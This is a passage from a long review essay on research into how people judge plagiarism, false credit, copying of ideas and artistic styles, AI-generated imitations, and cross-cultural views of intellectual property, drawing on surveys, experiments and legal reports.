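Whether copyright protected what was taken made almost no difference to these judgments. People found Brian's plagiarism about as unacceptable when he took only an unwritten plot as when he took a written story. This is evidence against the view that people object to copying because they have absorbed the rules of copyright.

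The uplifting novel is the most useful case for separating lies from false credit. Its author, David Harris, publishes it as "David Silverwind", and not even his close friends know who wrote it. Readers are therefore wrong about the author's name, but hardly anyone objected. The reputational account predicts this, because nobody gets admiration for work they didn't do. Pen names are a familiar convention, though, and many readers would not regard them as lies, so the case is weaker evidence against the lie explanation than it may seem.

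The racist novel is much weaker evidence. Darcy and colleagues expected people to object because the pen name protects the author from a bad reputation he deserves. But the book also justifies terrorism, and participants may have been condemning him for writing it. Testing this would require a version in which he publishes it under his real name.

In the ghostwriting case, Mark, a wealthy businessman with no writing experience, wants to be known as an author. He hires Tyler, who agrees to write the whole book for him, yet 85% objected. In the AI case, Michael submits an AI-written story without changing a word, and no human writer expected credit for it. In both cases, as with the poem Emma got from ChatGPT, people objected even though no author had lost credit against their will.

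Harm and permission may also affect the ratings. In the three cases where someone takes a human author's work without consent, between 93% and 95% of people objected, and the average ratings were between 1.31 and 1.54. For ghostwriting and AI, the averages were about half a point more lenient. Choung and Kim likewise found that people judge copying from AI less harshly than copying from a human, partly because they think AI is less able to suffer harm. Darcy and colleagues' stories differ from one another, so exact comparisons are risky, but people seem to object mostly to the false credit, and somewhat more when an author loses out.

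Judgments of ghostwriting also depend heavily on the details of the story. In Silver and Shaw's experiment, Sarah bought a song from Ruby, a friend who only played for fun, and claimed it as her own. Mark, a rich man, took the credit for a little-known professional's book. Both had paid for the work and the credit, but participants on average rated Sarah only slightly on the "wrong" side of neutral and Mark well into the unacceptable half. If details like these can change people's judgments so much, a single figure for "ghostwriting" can't be a reliable guide to every such arrangement.

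### Who took part, and what the stories leave out

Darcy and colleagues tested only people in the United States, whom they recruited online, and so did Brake and colleagues. Several of Silver and Shaw's experiments were also small, with about 30 people reading each version of a story. The later studies are much larger and found the same broad pattern, so I doubt that the main result is a fluke. I am less sure that it holds for people who never take online surveys.

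A more serious limitation is that most of the cases are blatant. The plagiarists know whose work they have, and they usually take all of it and claim it outright. Participants also know the whole story, which an ordinary reader almost never knows. Real disputes are often about someone who reworked an idea, forgot where it came from or arrived at it independently. Silver and Shaw say they did not study how much a person has to change an idea to deserve credit for it.

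Brake and colleagues told 282 people that a set share of Emma's poem, from 20% to 80%, came from another source. Participants condemned her more as the share rose. This suggests they were judging by degree, though most real cases are much less clear-cut than a poem with a known percentage of copied material.

### What false credit does not explain

The reputational account barely addresses economic loss. In the eight cases, the only copier who credits the original creator is James, and he gives his story away. Darcy and colleagues did not test how people judge a copier who gives full credit and makes a lot of money. They suggest that if a band earned a great deal from playing other people's songs, the public might want it to share the revenue as well as name the songwriters. If the band did name them, nobody would be confused about who wrote the songs, so an objection to it keeping all the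 revenue would have to rest on fairness, property or the songwriters' loss of income.

Respect for effort is also only partly explained. Alex had spent months on the plot that Brian took, and we don't know whether people would have been as angry if the plot had come to Alex in a dream. Burgmer and colleagues found that adults can value labour more than ideas. Darcy and colleagues can partly account for this, because they expect people to be more grateful for something that took more work. But some people may feel that nobody should be rewarded for work they skipped, even if the audience knows about the copying and doesn't admire the wrong person.

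People also care about who was first. *Intuitive credit attribution and the priority rule* describes three experiments in which UK participants judged scientists with competing claims to a discovery. Participants gave less credit to a scientist who could have copied a rival, and more to one who made a discovery public. But they favoured the first discoverer more when they awarded credit than when they rated competence or gratitude. If credit only measured how able and helpful people are, the second of two equally able scientists should get about as much as the first. The extra weight on being first looks more like a property rule, similar to the one children applied when they gave the dragon song to the boy who came up with it.

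The people in all these experiments were judging strangers, and someone whose own idea has been taken may care about different things. According to the University of Toronto's *Properly crediting employees for their ideas is key*, employees whose ideas were stolen at work felt they had lost ownership, recognition and opportunity, and they were angry about it. They reacted less strongly when the organisation took simple steps to restore the credit. That fits the reputational account, but recognition also affects who gets promoted, so the employees may have wanted the credit partly for its career benefits.

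## Does giving credit make copying acceptable?

If people object to plagiarism mainly because the wrong person gets the credit, naming the right person should remove most of the objection. In U.S. surveys, a majority would indeed let someone copy another person's work without permission as long as the copier credited that person. But giving credit does not replace permission under the law or in some creative professions.

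### What people think the law is for

American judges and legal scholars mostly justify intellectual property law, including copyright and patents, by arguing that people would have less incentive to create if anyone could copy and sell the results. In *Intellectual Property Law's Plagiarism Fallacy*, Mandel, Fast and Olson (2016) suspected that the public saw a different purpose for these laws. They asked 116 American adults to rank four reasons for having them by how much they agreed with each.

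Three of the reasons came from legal theory: the incentive to create; natural rights, the view that people deserve to control what their labour produces; and expression, the view that owning their creations helps people express themselves and helps culture develop. Mandel and colleagues added the prevention of plagiarism. In *Intuitive intellectual property law* (2017), Fast, Olson and Mandel repeated the exercise with 506 adults whom a recruitment company had chosen to match the US population in age, gender and race.

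| Reason ranked first | Mandel and colleagues (116 people) | Fast and colleagues (506 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing plagiarism | 37% | 39% |
| Natural rights | 26% | 24% |
| Incentives | 26% | 21% |
| Expression | 11% | 16% |

Preventing plagiarism was the most popular reason in both studies, but about six in ten people ranked another reason first. In the larger study, 19% ranked preventing plagiarism last.

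Mandel and colleagues call the popular answer a fallacy because, as far as they can tell, no legal expert has ever proposed plagiarism as the basis of intellectual property law. Under US law, someone who copies a protected work still infringes even if they name the author. Naming the author can even hurt the copier in court, because it is evidence that the copying was deliberate.

A quiz in the larger study is more direct evidence than the ranking that people are mistaken about the law. Participants answered 3.3 of 10 multiple-choice questions about the law correctly on average, when guessing would have given them 2.5. The ranking alone does not show a mistake, because someone can know that Congress wanted to encourage invention and still think that stopping plagiarism is a better reason. There are also signs of the mistake outside the laboratory. By January 2017, more than six million YouTube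 videos carried a note such as "no copyright intended", which has no legal effect.

### How much difference credit makes

Mandel and colleagues also wrote stories about copying in six fields and gave three of them to each of 443 people. In one version of the music story, someone buys a song as an MP3 file, adds a short introduction and emails it to several people. Half of the participants said whether the copying should be allowed, and the other half said whether the law allows it. Both groups then answered again, supposing that the copier had named the creator, had permission, made no money or was copying for education.

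The table gives the share who thought that copying a complete work should be allowed.

| Field | No credit or permission | With credit | With permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 44% | 51% | 93% |
| Music | 59% | 74% | 100% |
| Painting | 38% | 73% | 95% |
| Medicine | 48% | 55% | 97% |
| Electronics | 20% | 39% | 83% |
| Software | 24% | 46% | 95% |

Each figure comes from only a few dozen people, so the differences between fields are uncertain, but credit made copying more acceptable in all six. When stories about copying part of a work are included, 62% of answers favoured allowing the copying if the copier gave credit. Answers in the national sample were similar. Depending on the field, 48% to 58% would allow the copying without credit and 62% to 73% with it, even though every story described something illegal in the United States.

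These results support the reputational account less strongly than they might seem to. If false credit were people's main worry, naming the creator should have raised ratings more than the other changes did. On a scale from 1 (definitely not allowed) to 6 (definitely allowed), the average rating rose from 3.62 to 4.24 when the copier gave credit. It rose about as much when the copier made no money (4.13) or was copying for education (4.31), and far more with permission (5.36). Participants also judged the version with credit just after judging the same story without it, which may have suggested to them that credit ought to matter.

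This may be partly because there was little false credit to remove. Someone who receives a song by email doesn't assume that the sender wrote it. The copying in these stories is closer to ordinary piracy than to Brian publishing his coworker's plot as his own, which may be why so many participants accepted it even without credit.

Before running the other studies, Mandel and colleagues asked 50 people an open question about what makes copying unacceptable. The most common answers, given by 40%, concerned the financial effects on the creator or the copier. The second most common, given by 28%, was failure to acknowledge the creator.

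### Seeds and discs

In their working paper *You Wouldn't Steal a Car*, which Econlib's *Everyone Take Copies* describes, the economists Joy Buchanan and Bart Wilson studied copying through a computer game instead of asking people for their opinions. Players produced and exchanged two kinds of goods, seeds and discs. Taking someone's seed left that person without it, while taking a disc gave the taker a copy and left the original with its owner. Players could chat freely during the game, and Buchanan and Wilson looked at the words they chose.

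Players called taking seeds "stealing" and often told each other to stop, but they never told anyone to stop copying discs. One wrote, "ok so disks cant be stolen so everyone take copies", and explained that someone who gives away a disc still has it. The paper takes its title from an anti-piracy advertisement that the American film industry showed in cinemas in the early 2000s. The advertisement compared downloading a film to stealing a car, but the players evidently did not see copying as theft.

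However, every disc had its maker's colour, so everyone could see who had created it, however many times it changed hands. We therefore can't tell whether the players accepted copying because the owner kept the original, because the credit was secure, or both. Economist Writing Every Day's *Summary of You Wouldn't Steal a Car* (2026) suggests changing this feature in future work. The Econlib article points out that, unlike the disc makers, the creators whose work informs a language model's answers often get no credit.

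An earlier game by the same two economists suggests that people's expectations also matter. According to Economist Writing Every Day's *Chat Transcripts from Property Experiments* (2023), players who had never had protection against copying did not call it theft. The only explicit objection came from a player who had lost that protection: "stop re-selling my colors or ill stop making". This player objected to other people selling the work, and credit would not have resolved that.

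### What creators would give up to be named

Observers may be generous with other people's work, so it helps to know how much creators value credit. Sprigman, Buccafusco and Burns (2013), in *What's a Name Worth?*, tried to measure that value in dollars. They entered photographers in a contest with 100 entries and a $1,000 prize, and asked each for the lowest price they would accept for their chance at the money. They told some photographers that if they sold this chance and their picture won, a major website would publish it, either with or without their name.

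Among 77 professionals and serious amateurs, the average price was $440 with no prospect of publication, $339 with anonymous publication and $235 with publication under their own name. They were therefore willing to give up about $205 for the prospect of being both published and credited. The gap of about $104 between named and anonymous publication could be due to chance in a group this small.

In another experiment, Sprigman and colleagues tested the effect of being named on its own. About 420 aspiring photographers each set a price for letting a designer use a photograph in a competition for a $200 prize.

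- Photographers in one group learned that the designer would credit them. They asked for $40.17 on average, and for $54.94 if they had to give up the credit, a difference of $14.77.
- Photographers in the other group learned that they would get no credit. They asked for $42.36, and would accept $38.75 if the designer named them after all, a difference of $3.61.

The same credit was worth four times as much to people who already expected it. Sprigman and colleagues attribute this to a familiar bias in which people demand more to give up something they have than they would pay to get it. If they are right, the value of credit depends on what authors are used to, and the same omission will bother some of them much more than others.

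In both groups, the photographers who were going to be named still wanted about $40, so they accepted credit as only part of the payment.

Other creators put a higher value on their names. For *The Valuation of Moral Rights*, Bechtold and Engel (2017) offered to buy moral rights from more than 200 authors in 24 countries. According to the Innovation Growth Lab, most refused to sell at any price. Some may have cared more about preventing distortion of their text than about being named.

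People who give their work away often still want to be named. The organisation Creative Commons writes free licences that authors can use to let anyone copy their work on certain conditions. Sprigman and colleagues report that about 98% of the people who used these licences chose to require attribution, and in 2004 the organisation stopped offering licences without that requirement. Credit is enough for these authors because they have already given permission and asked for no money.

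### Comedians, chefs and fan-fiction writers

Stand-up comedians take the opposite view. Oliar and Sprigman (2008), in *There's No Free Laugh (Anymore)*, interviewed 19 working comedians in the United States and found that they treat performing someone else's joke as theft. Many of them used the word "plagiarism" for taking even a fairly abstract comic idea, with or without attribution. One said that anyone can joke about having sex in a church, but once a comedian adds a priest who catches the couple, no one else can use the idea. The rule never expires, whereas copyright ends 70 years after the author's death.

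Comedians enforce these rules themselves. Oliar and Sprigman found no copyright lawsuits between rival comedians. A comedian who suspects theft usually talks to the other person first, and often one of them agrees to drop the joke. If that fails, comedians may warn club bookers about the thief or refuse to appear on the same bill. Some clubs flash a light to tell the performer on stage that a known joke thief has walked in.

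Credit probably does so little for comedians because a joke can lose its value once people have heard it. If two comedians have similar jokes and one performs theirs on television, the other will generally stop telling theirs, partly because audiences would think it was stolen. If a rival told a joke on television and named its author, the author would still be left with a joke that many people had already heard, which makes jokes more like the seeds in Buchanan and Wilson's game than the discs.

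An author also gains little from being named, because most audiences don't care who wrote the material. The comedians guessed that only 10% to 20% of the people in a club do.

The profession's history supports this explanation. Until about the 1960s, comedians told strings of stock jokes, took them from one another freely and competed on delivery. The rules against joke theft developed as comedians began to write more personal material, which made the text more valuable. Oliar and Sprigman think the rules in turn encouraged comedians to write original jokes, because rivals could no longer take them. *Of Coase and Comics, or, The Comedy of Copyright*, a reply to their article, adds that the explanation must also include the market for record albums.

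Chefs give credit a larger role. Emmanuelle Fauchart and Eric von Hippel studied leading French chefs in 2008 and found that they expect colleagues to name the inventor of an important recipe. But they also expect colleagues not to copy a recipe exactly or pass on a secret one without permission. A chef can keep serving a dish after a rival adapts it, but an exact copy nearby might draw customers away.

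Fan-fiction writers could not work under the comedians' rules, because they borrow other people's characters. They usually post their stories for free, often with a note naming the original creator. James did this in Darcy and colleagues' story, and hardly anyone objected. Fan-fiction readers generally know the original and may also buy its next volume.

These differences suggest that credit is most likely to satisfy creators when copying doesn't stop them from using and selling their work. This is a conjecture from separate studies of three groups, and it won't cover everyone. Some communities, for example, restrict who may use a song or design for reasons unrelated to sales.

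### A paywalled article with the author's name on it

Suppose a user asks an AI model for a newspaper article that only subscribers can read. The model reproduces all 1,500 words, with the reporter's name, the newspaper and the date at the top.

The citation fully resolves the objection about false credit, because readers will credit the reporter for the work rather than the model or the user. They can also check the original and judge how far to trust the reporting. If the reporter mainly wants recognition, the copy may even help by bringing the article to more readers.

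Crediting the newspaper does not give the model permission to share the article. The newspaper chose to show it only to subscribers, and the model has shown it to someone who may not be one. Among the people who judged the copying of a complete book, 51% would allow it with credit and 93% with permission, so a large minority did not accept credit as a substitute for permission.

The objection about payment also remains. The newspaper still has its article, just as the disc makers still had their discs, but it earns money by selling access, which this user no longer needs to buy. The reporter and the newspaper may also have different interests. Under US law an employer often owns the copyright in what its staff write, so the reporter could get credit while the newspaper loses the sale.

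A US court would not treat the citation as a defence. It would ask whether the copying was fair use, a copyright exception for purposes such as criticism, teaching and news reporting. Judges consider the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much was copied and the effect on the market for the original. They weigh all the circumstances, but the last two factors count against a complete copy that replaces a subscription.

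The public's reaction is harder to predict. Many people in these surveys would probably tolerate one person sending a credited copy to a few friends. A model could do the same for every user who asks, at a much greater cost to the newspaper, and none of the surveys described copying on that scale.

If the model instead reports the main facts in its own words, names the reporter and links to the article, most of the objections about permission become weaker. Copyright does not cover facts, and Mandel and colleagues' participants were much more willing to allow the copying of ideas (5.07 out of 6 on average) than of complete works (3.74). But a user who only wanted the facts may still decide not to subscribe, and a citation doesn't replace the subscription revenue that helps pay the reporter.

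## Do people object to copying a style?

Some people do, but the objection seems weaker than the objection to plagiarism, and opinion seems more divided. Far fewer studies have measured it. Even artists disagree about whether an AI picture in their style belongs to them. The clearest experimental finding is that people judge the same imitation more harshly when they think a machine made it.

### Words, ideas and manner

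Suppose a living novelist opens a book with the sentence "My mother sold the piano on a Tuesday, and by Friday my father had learned to whistle." Another writer who prints this sentence in their own book has copied the novelist's words. If they instead write a different scene, in which a family loses its source of music and the father finds a simple replacement, they have copied a plot idea.

The style is harder to point to. It might consist of reporting a painful event flatly, naming the exact days of the week, and saving the joke for late in the story. A reader would need several pages to recognise it, and another writer could use all of it in a story about a different subject.

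US copyright covers the text of the novel, including this sentence, although fair use may allow someone to quote it. Copyright doesn't protect the bare plot idea, but a writer who followed a long series of the novel's particular scenes could infringe. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1*, a July 2024 report from the U.S. Copyright Office, states that copyright "does not protect artistic style as a separate element of a work". The law treats a style as closer to an idea than to an expression, and an artist's style is usually hard to define apart from particular works.

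A picture that a model makes "in the style of" an artist may also reproduce protected parts of a specific picture, which can infringe copyright. The legal scholar Benjamin Sobel, whom the Office cites, argues that some of what people call style is already protectable sometimes.

Other laws may give artists a claim against a seller who misleads buyers about who made a work or, in some states, against someone who exploits a style that the public closely identifies with one performer. Many artists and authors asked the Office for more protection than these laws give. The Office called their concerns serious but did not recommend a new right in style, partly because the existing laws may be enough. American law therefore comes closest to protecting a style when the public might be confused about who made something, which is also when the reputational account predicts the most anger.

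### Imitation by people and by machines

Avery and Schuster ran the most direct experiment, reported in *AI Artists on the Stand* (2025). They told 397 adults in the United States about Jessica Cassatt, an emerging painter, and a large company that wanted advertising images "in the style of Jessica Cassatt". Some participants read that the company hired a human designer, and the others read that it used an AI image generator. In both versions, the designer or generator drew on a broad knowledge of art that included Cassatt's paintings, and the company used one of the ten resulting images. Cassatt believed the company had ripped off her work, and sued.

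Participants then saw Cassatt's picture next to the company's. The pictures were the same whether the imitator was a person or a machine. Avery and Schuster also swapped the original and the imitation for half the participants, so the quirks of one picture could not explain the results. They told everyone that copyright does not protect style. Participants rated their agreement with three statements from 0 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree).

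| Statement | Human designer | AI generator |
|---|---|---|
| The two works are substantially similar | 2.60 | 3.32 |
| If I were the artist, I would sue | 2.50 | 3.36 |
| If I were on the jury, I would find infringement | 2.35 | 3.20 |

Participants also awarded Cassatt more when the company had used AI, an average of $7,719 compared with $5,931 when it had not, according to the Terry College of Business' *AI art may lead to more lawsuits*.

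Participants clearly rated the two cases differently, but neither rating was strong. On average, they leaned against finding infringement by the human designer and were only just above neutral about the AI. They were also judging whether the law was broken, and someone could think the company behaved badly without thinking it broke the law. The experiment is good evidence that people hold machines to a stricter standard, but much weaker evidence that they condemn imitating a style in itself.

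The company used a single image in both versions, so participants weren't reacting to a larger number of imitations. They may have been reacting to a lack of effort. Avery and Schuster expected people to see AI as an unfair shortcut, and they cite earlier research in which people were more likely to find two works similar if the original had taken a lot of labour.

Knowing more about the technology also seems to make people stricter. A 2026 article in Scientific American describes experiments with AI images that imitated the Spanish painter Joaquín Sorolla. Participants who learned how such systems work found the images less morally acceptable, but no less attractive. Their moral judgment did not change when they heard that some of the art had sold, won praise or been exhibited. Sorolla died in 1923, so people can disapprove even when the artist no longer has a career to damage. However,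 the participants may have disapproved of AI art in general rather than of copying his style.

Neither project compared living artists with dead ones, credited imitations with uncredited ones, or one picture with thousands. In *Pilot Study on Student Public Opinion Regarding GAI*, Lamberti, Kim and Lawrence (2026) did ask separately whether it is "okay" to use AI to create art in the style of a deceased artist and in the style of a living one. But only three of the 68 students they approached took part, so the study is useful mainly for the wording of its questions.

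### How far the plagiarism studies reach

The studies of plagiarism suggest when people might object to a copied style. If they mainly object to false credit, they should mind an imitation less when a label names the artist who invented the style than when the imitator appears to have invented it. The mild reaction to James's credited fan fiction fits this prediction, although he borrowed characters rather than a style. People would probably object to a false claim even if the artist were dead, since they still blamed someone who published a long-dead author's novel as their own.

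False credit can also go to the artist who was imitated, when people think the imitation is the artist's own work. An anonymous artist told the Copyright Office that in November 2023 the top Google result for the American artist Kelly McKernan was an AI-generated imitation of her style.

This could hurt for the same reason that the children in Shaw and Olson's experiments minded when someone was credited with a poor story they hadn't written. Artists often think that AI imitations are poor. In *The Art That Poses Back* (2026), artists graded AI pastiches of their own work. The grades averaged 3.58 out of 10 for how well they recognised their style and 4.83 for aesthetic value, but varied widely from artist to artist. An artist who finds a poor imitation under their name has a complaint about their reputation, and more attribution would make the problem worse.

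The plagiarism studies cannot establish what people think of an honest imitation that a machine repeats a million times, because nearly all of their stories involve a false claim about a particular work. Brake and colleagues could tell participants what percentage of a poem came from another source, but nobody can say what percentage of a style is borrowed, since every artist's style draws on earlier ones.

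### What artists think

*Glaze* (2023), a paper about protecting artists from style imitation by image generators, surveyed 1,207 people, nearly all of them professional artists. Of the artists, 97% expected AI imitation to reduce some artists' job security, and 88% expected it to discourage new students. A handful of professional artists passed the survey on to their own communities, so worried artists may have been more likely to answer.

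An artist can expect harm from imitation without claiming to own a style. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) reports a survey of 252 artists on whether AI art that imitates their style should "be considered your property as the original artist". About 44% agreed, 36% disagreed and 20% were neutral. An artist could reject the word "property" and still think that the imitation was wrong or that they deserved some payment. Even so, fewer than half claimed ownership, although they stood to gain from it.

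The same artists agreed much more about disclosure. Some 81% wanted the makers of AI models to disclose in detail which art they train on. They disagreed about what compensation would be fair. About a quarter chose some kind of revenue share, 22% wanted no payment as long as nobody used their work for profit, and 20% would donate their work.

Similar surveys of writers and large public polls about imitating named creators are hard to find. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, told the Copyright Office that authors who spent years developing a voice are finding imitations of their work on sale. Its submission doesn't show how many writers share this complaint.

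### Would readers choose the imitation?

An imitation can take sales from an artist only if people like it enough to buy it. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) tested whether readers prefer imitations by AI models to those by skilled human writers.

The researchers paid 28 writers from leading US graduate programmes $75 for each passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Three AI models, which newer ones have since overtaken, wrote passages from the same instructions: 20 samples of the author's prose, a description of the style and an outline of the content.

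Chakrabarty and colleagues then bought the complete works of 30 of the living authors and trained a separate version of GPT-4o, one of the three models, on each author's books. They left out the passages that the writers and models had to recreate.

The judges were the 28 writers, who never assessed their own work, and 516 college-educated readers in the United States and the United Kingdom. They compared a human passage with an AI passage without knowing which was which. For some pairs, they chose the better-written passage. For others, they also saw the real author's passage and chose which of the two better captured the author's style. The table shows roughly how often they chose the AI passage.

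| Judges and question | AI with instructions only | AI trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers: closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers: better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: better written | 57% | 70% |

Training on an author's books reversed the trained writers' preference. Chakrabarty and colleagues found no verbatim copying and little overlap in wording with the original passages, so the models weren't just reproducing the books. The median cost of training a model and producing 100,000 words was $81, not including the human work of turning the raw text into a publishable book. The writers would have charged about $25,000 for a novel of that length.

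The paper's statistics can make the preferences sound stronger than they were. It reports odds ratios, which are the basis for the "instructions only" percentages above, and describes the trained writers' initial verdict as a six- to eight-fold preference for human work. For a choice between two passages, this kind of odds ratio is the square of how many times more often people chose one than the other, so the trained writers chose the human passage between two and three times as often as the alternative.

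The human writers were also imitators, so the experiment shows that readers often prefer a machine's imitation of Atwood to a graduate student's, not that they prefer it to a new book by Atwood. Each specially trained model supplied only one passage, and the general readers barely agreed about which passages were better.

Buyers may also care who wrote a book. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* reports 16 experiments with 27,491 people, who rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI model had written it or helped write it. The average drop was 6.2%, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. A drop of that size might not outweigh a strong preference for the AI book, especially if it is much cheaper. Chakrabarty and colleagues leave open whether their result would hold if the AI writing were labeled.

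None of this measures moral approval. A reader can enjoy an imitation of a favourite author and still think nobody should have made it.

### The Studio Ghibli images

In March 2025, OpenAI released a new image generator in ChatGPT, and users began turning their photographs into pictures in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company that made *Spirited Away*. They shared the pictures widely on social media. *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, the U.S. Copyright Office's May 2025 report on AI training, quotes a description of the result as "a tsunami of images".

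The artist Karla Ortiz, who was suing the makers of other image generators, told the Associated Press that OpenAI was exploiting the studio's name, work and reputation to promote its products. The Copyright Office said the images could undermine the studio's opportunities to license its work.

Other critics circulated a remark from a 2016 documentary, in which Hayao Miyazaki, the studio's co-founder, called a piece of AI animation "an insult to life itself". He was reacting to a figure that dragged itself along the ground by its head, not to an imitation of his own drawings.

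OpenAI defended the Studio Ghibli-style images as fan creations. It said its tool refused requests for the style of an individual living artist but allowed the broader styles of studios. This distinction is awkward to apply to Studio Ghibli, since Miyazaki is alive and many people associate the studio's style with him.

False credit can explain very little of the anger. People called the pictures "Ghibli-style", so viewers knew where the style came from and had no reason to admire the user for inventing it. The objections were mostly about permission, payment and the number of images. Ortiz's complaint is closer to Brake and colleagues' finding that people dislike unearned benefits in general. Here the benefit was publicity for OpenAI.

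### Learning by imitation

People who want styles to stay free for anyone to copy argue that all artists learn by imitating others. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *From Style Replication to Style Exploration*, interviewed ten professional digital artists in East Asia about how they developed their styles. All ten began by collecting other artists' work. One described trying to imitate several artists and then working what they had learned "into my personal drawing style".

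If artists owned their styles, a student might need permission for this kind of practice, and a professional could be sued over a picture that merely looked familiar. Google told the Copyright Office that a law protecting style would "inhibit creativity and impoverish the public domain". The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a similar argument. It also called style particularly "elusive", which suggests that artists would struggle to know what they were allowed to do.

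This is a strong argument against a general right in style, but a weaker defence of asking a model for a finished imitation, because the user may learn nothing from it. The artists whom Wang and colleagues interviewed analysed other people's pictures to learn why their makers had chosen certain colours or shapes. None of them used AI to develop a style, and one said that looking at AI results made their own ideas "get locked in too easily".

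Opponents reply that even if imitation is old, machines have changed its scale. A human imitator has to learn the style and then spend time on each picture, whereas a model can produce a virtually unlimited number on request. In its 2025 report, the Copyright Office accepted that this difference in scale could matter when courts decide whether training on copyrighted work is fair use. It reasoned that thousands of AI-generated romance novels would probably reduce sales of the human novels the AI had trained on, and that imitations of a creator's style could harm that creator's market even if they didn't copy any particular work.

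This theory, which the Office calls market dilution, would not let anyone own a style. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that a thousand people could read Barbara Cartland and write competing romances without infringing her copyright. They think AI is different because the developer has to copy the books before the model can imitate them. On this view, the possible infringement is copying the books for training, and the imitations are evidence of the harm that copying does.

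The theory is contested. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office Releases Long Awaited Report on Generative AI Training* notes that the theory appears in neither the Copyright Act nor controlling case law, and the Copyright Office called it "uncharted territory". Federal judge Vince Chhabria accepted the theory in a case that 13 authors brought against Meta, but still ruled for Meta. He thought that famous authors with loyal readers would lose few sales and that unknown writers were more at risk. Chakrabarty and colleagues think famous authors are vulnerable too, because readers liked the imitations of their distinctive voices.

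*Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, a review of research by Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues (2026), reports that books written with AI assistance rose from almost none in 2022 to more than half of new releases in 2025, while new releases on Amazon roughly tripled. Average quality fell, but there were more moderately good books, and by one estimate the value readers got beyond what they paid rose by about 7%.

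Readers may therefore have gained while authors faced more competition. These figures cover AI-assisted books of every kind. A large number of new romances that imitate no particular author could also reduce sales for Cartland's successors, and a ban on imitating named authors would do little to prevent that.

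## Do people in different countries judge copying and citation differently?

People in different countries seem to agree more about blatant plagiarism than about who owns an idea or when a writer needs to cite a source. Their differences often don't fit the familiar contrast between a West that respects individual authors and an East that shares ideas freely. In most of the studies, knowing someone's country would not help much in predicting their answers.

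Little evidence compares how people in different countries judge false credit, because nearly all the experiments took place in the United States. One exception is Altay, Majima and Mercier's work on people who claim others' ideas, which included English and Japanese participants. Researchers who compare more countries have mostly asked about ownership, permission or academic rules instead.

### Children in three countries

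Fan Yang, Alex Shaw, Eric Garduno and Kristina Olson chose the United States, Mexico and China for their 2014 study because these countries protect ideas to different degrees. The United States has strong protection, China had no patent law until 1984, and Mexico falls in between. If children learn their dislike of copycats from a culture that protects ideas, the dislike should be strongest in the United States and weakest in China.

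The children, aged three to six, each watched three 30-second videos in their own language. According to the University of Washington, each video began with one puppet peeking at another puppet's drawing. The puppet that peeked then drew an identical picture, a similar one with different colours and shapes, or something completely different. After each video, the children rated how good or bad the puppets were.

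The five- and six-year-olds in all three countries disliked the copier, but the younger children's views differed by country. The American and Chinese three- and four-year-olds hardly distinguished between puppets that copied and puppets that drew something original, while the Mexican children of that age already preferred the latter. The Chinese preschoolers also rated the exact copier above the puppet that drew something similar, perhaps because they thought the aim was to follow a model accurately.

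These early differences don't match the strength of each country's laws, since the Mexican children were the first to object. They also seem to fade by the age of five, although the older children could still have minded copying to different degrees. The children judged one very simple case, while adults also have to decide about permission, payment and citation.

### Students in the United States and China

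Many people in Western countries believe that the Chinese public has little respect for intellectual property, and this belief has fed trade disputes for decades. Mandel, Olson and Fast (2020), in *Debunking Intellectual Property Myths*, tested it by giving students 12 short stories in which a person or public body took or copied a patented vaccine, a copyrighted textbook, a physical copy of a textbook, or land. Each kind of property appeared in three stories, one with a private person acting for their own benefit, one with a private person acting to help the public, and one with a public body acting to help the public. The students rated whether the law should allow each act, from 0 (definitely not allowed) to 100 (definitely allowed).

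In a pilot study, Mandel and colleagues compared 60 White Americans, 77 Americans of East Asian descent and 61 students who had grown up in East Asia, all attending the same American university. They found no overall difference between the groups in what they would allow. But the students from East Asia rated obeying property laws as more important, at 84 out of 100 on average, compared with about 76 in each American group.

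Students who choose to study in the United States may not have typical views, so the main study compared 101 White American students with 102 students at a university in Yunnan, in southern China. The table gives their average ratings across all four kinds of property.

| Who took the property, and why | American students | Chinese students |
|---|---|---|
| A private person, for their own benefit | 11 | 32 |
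| A private person, to help the public | 35 | 43 |
| A public body, to help the public | 38 | 45 |

The Americans wanted stronger rights mainly when someone was acting for their own benefit. The gap in the last row could be due to chance. For patents and copyrights, the two groups did not reliably differ in either situation where the public benefited. Mandel and colleagues urge some caution about this pattern because they noticed it only after plotting the results. An average of 32 is also still well on the "not allowed" side.

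The Chinese students were more willing than the Americans to let people take a physical book or a piece of land, as well as ideas, and they judged all four kinds of property in much the same way. The Americans treated a physical book differently from a copyrighted text. This is evidence against the theory that Chinese culture has a particular disregard for intellectual property. Mandel and colleagues suggest that the long history of emperors owning all property in China may have blurred distinctions between kinds of property, though the study didn't test this.

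Individualism does not neatly explain the results either. The students answered questions about how much they saw themselves as independent and how much as part of a group. The Americans scored higher on independence, as one would expect, but also on the group questions.

The Chinese students may also have been less lenient than they look. The answer slider started at 50, so someone who moves it less will give a higher rating to an action they dislike. But the Chinese students didn't hold back on every question. When asked how important it is to respect property rights, they moved the slider to 78 on average, close to the Americans' 82.

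These stories are about taking and copying, not credit. They suggest that American and Chinese students may disagree about when people need permission, but they don't show whether the two groups would disagree about a student who publishes someone else's poems under his own name.

### Who owns a song found on an old tape?

*Contested Universals* (Espinoza, 2023), an anthropology dissertation, covers far more of the world. For one chapter, Espinoza, Kristopher Smith and Clark Barrett presented the same stories to about 2,490 people in 12 groups. The groups come from eight countries, although the chapter's abstract gives the number as ten. There seems to be no later version in a journal.

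The stories are about a musician with a song, a doctor with a remedy for wounds, and an artist with a design of a bird. In one version, the man creates the song, remedy or design himself. In the other two, he finds it on an old tape or in an old book that he bought at a market. An unknown author created it in one of these versions, and in the other he recognises it as traditional. The traditional bird is a sacred symbol of a local Indigenous group.

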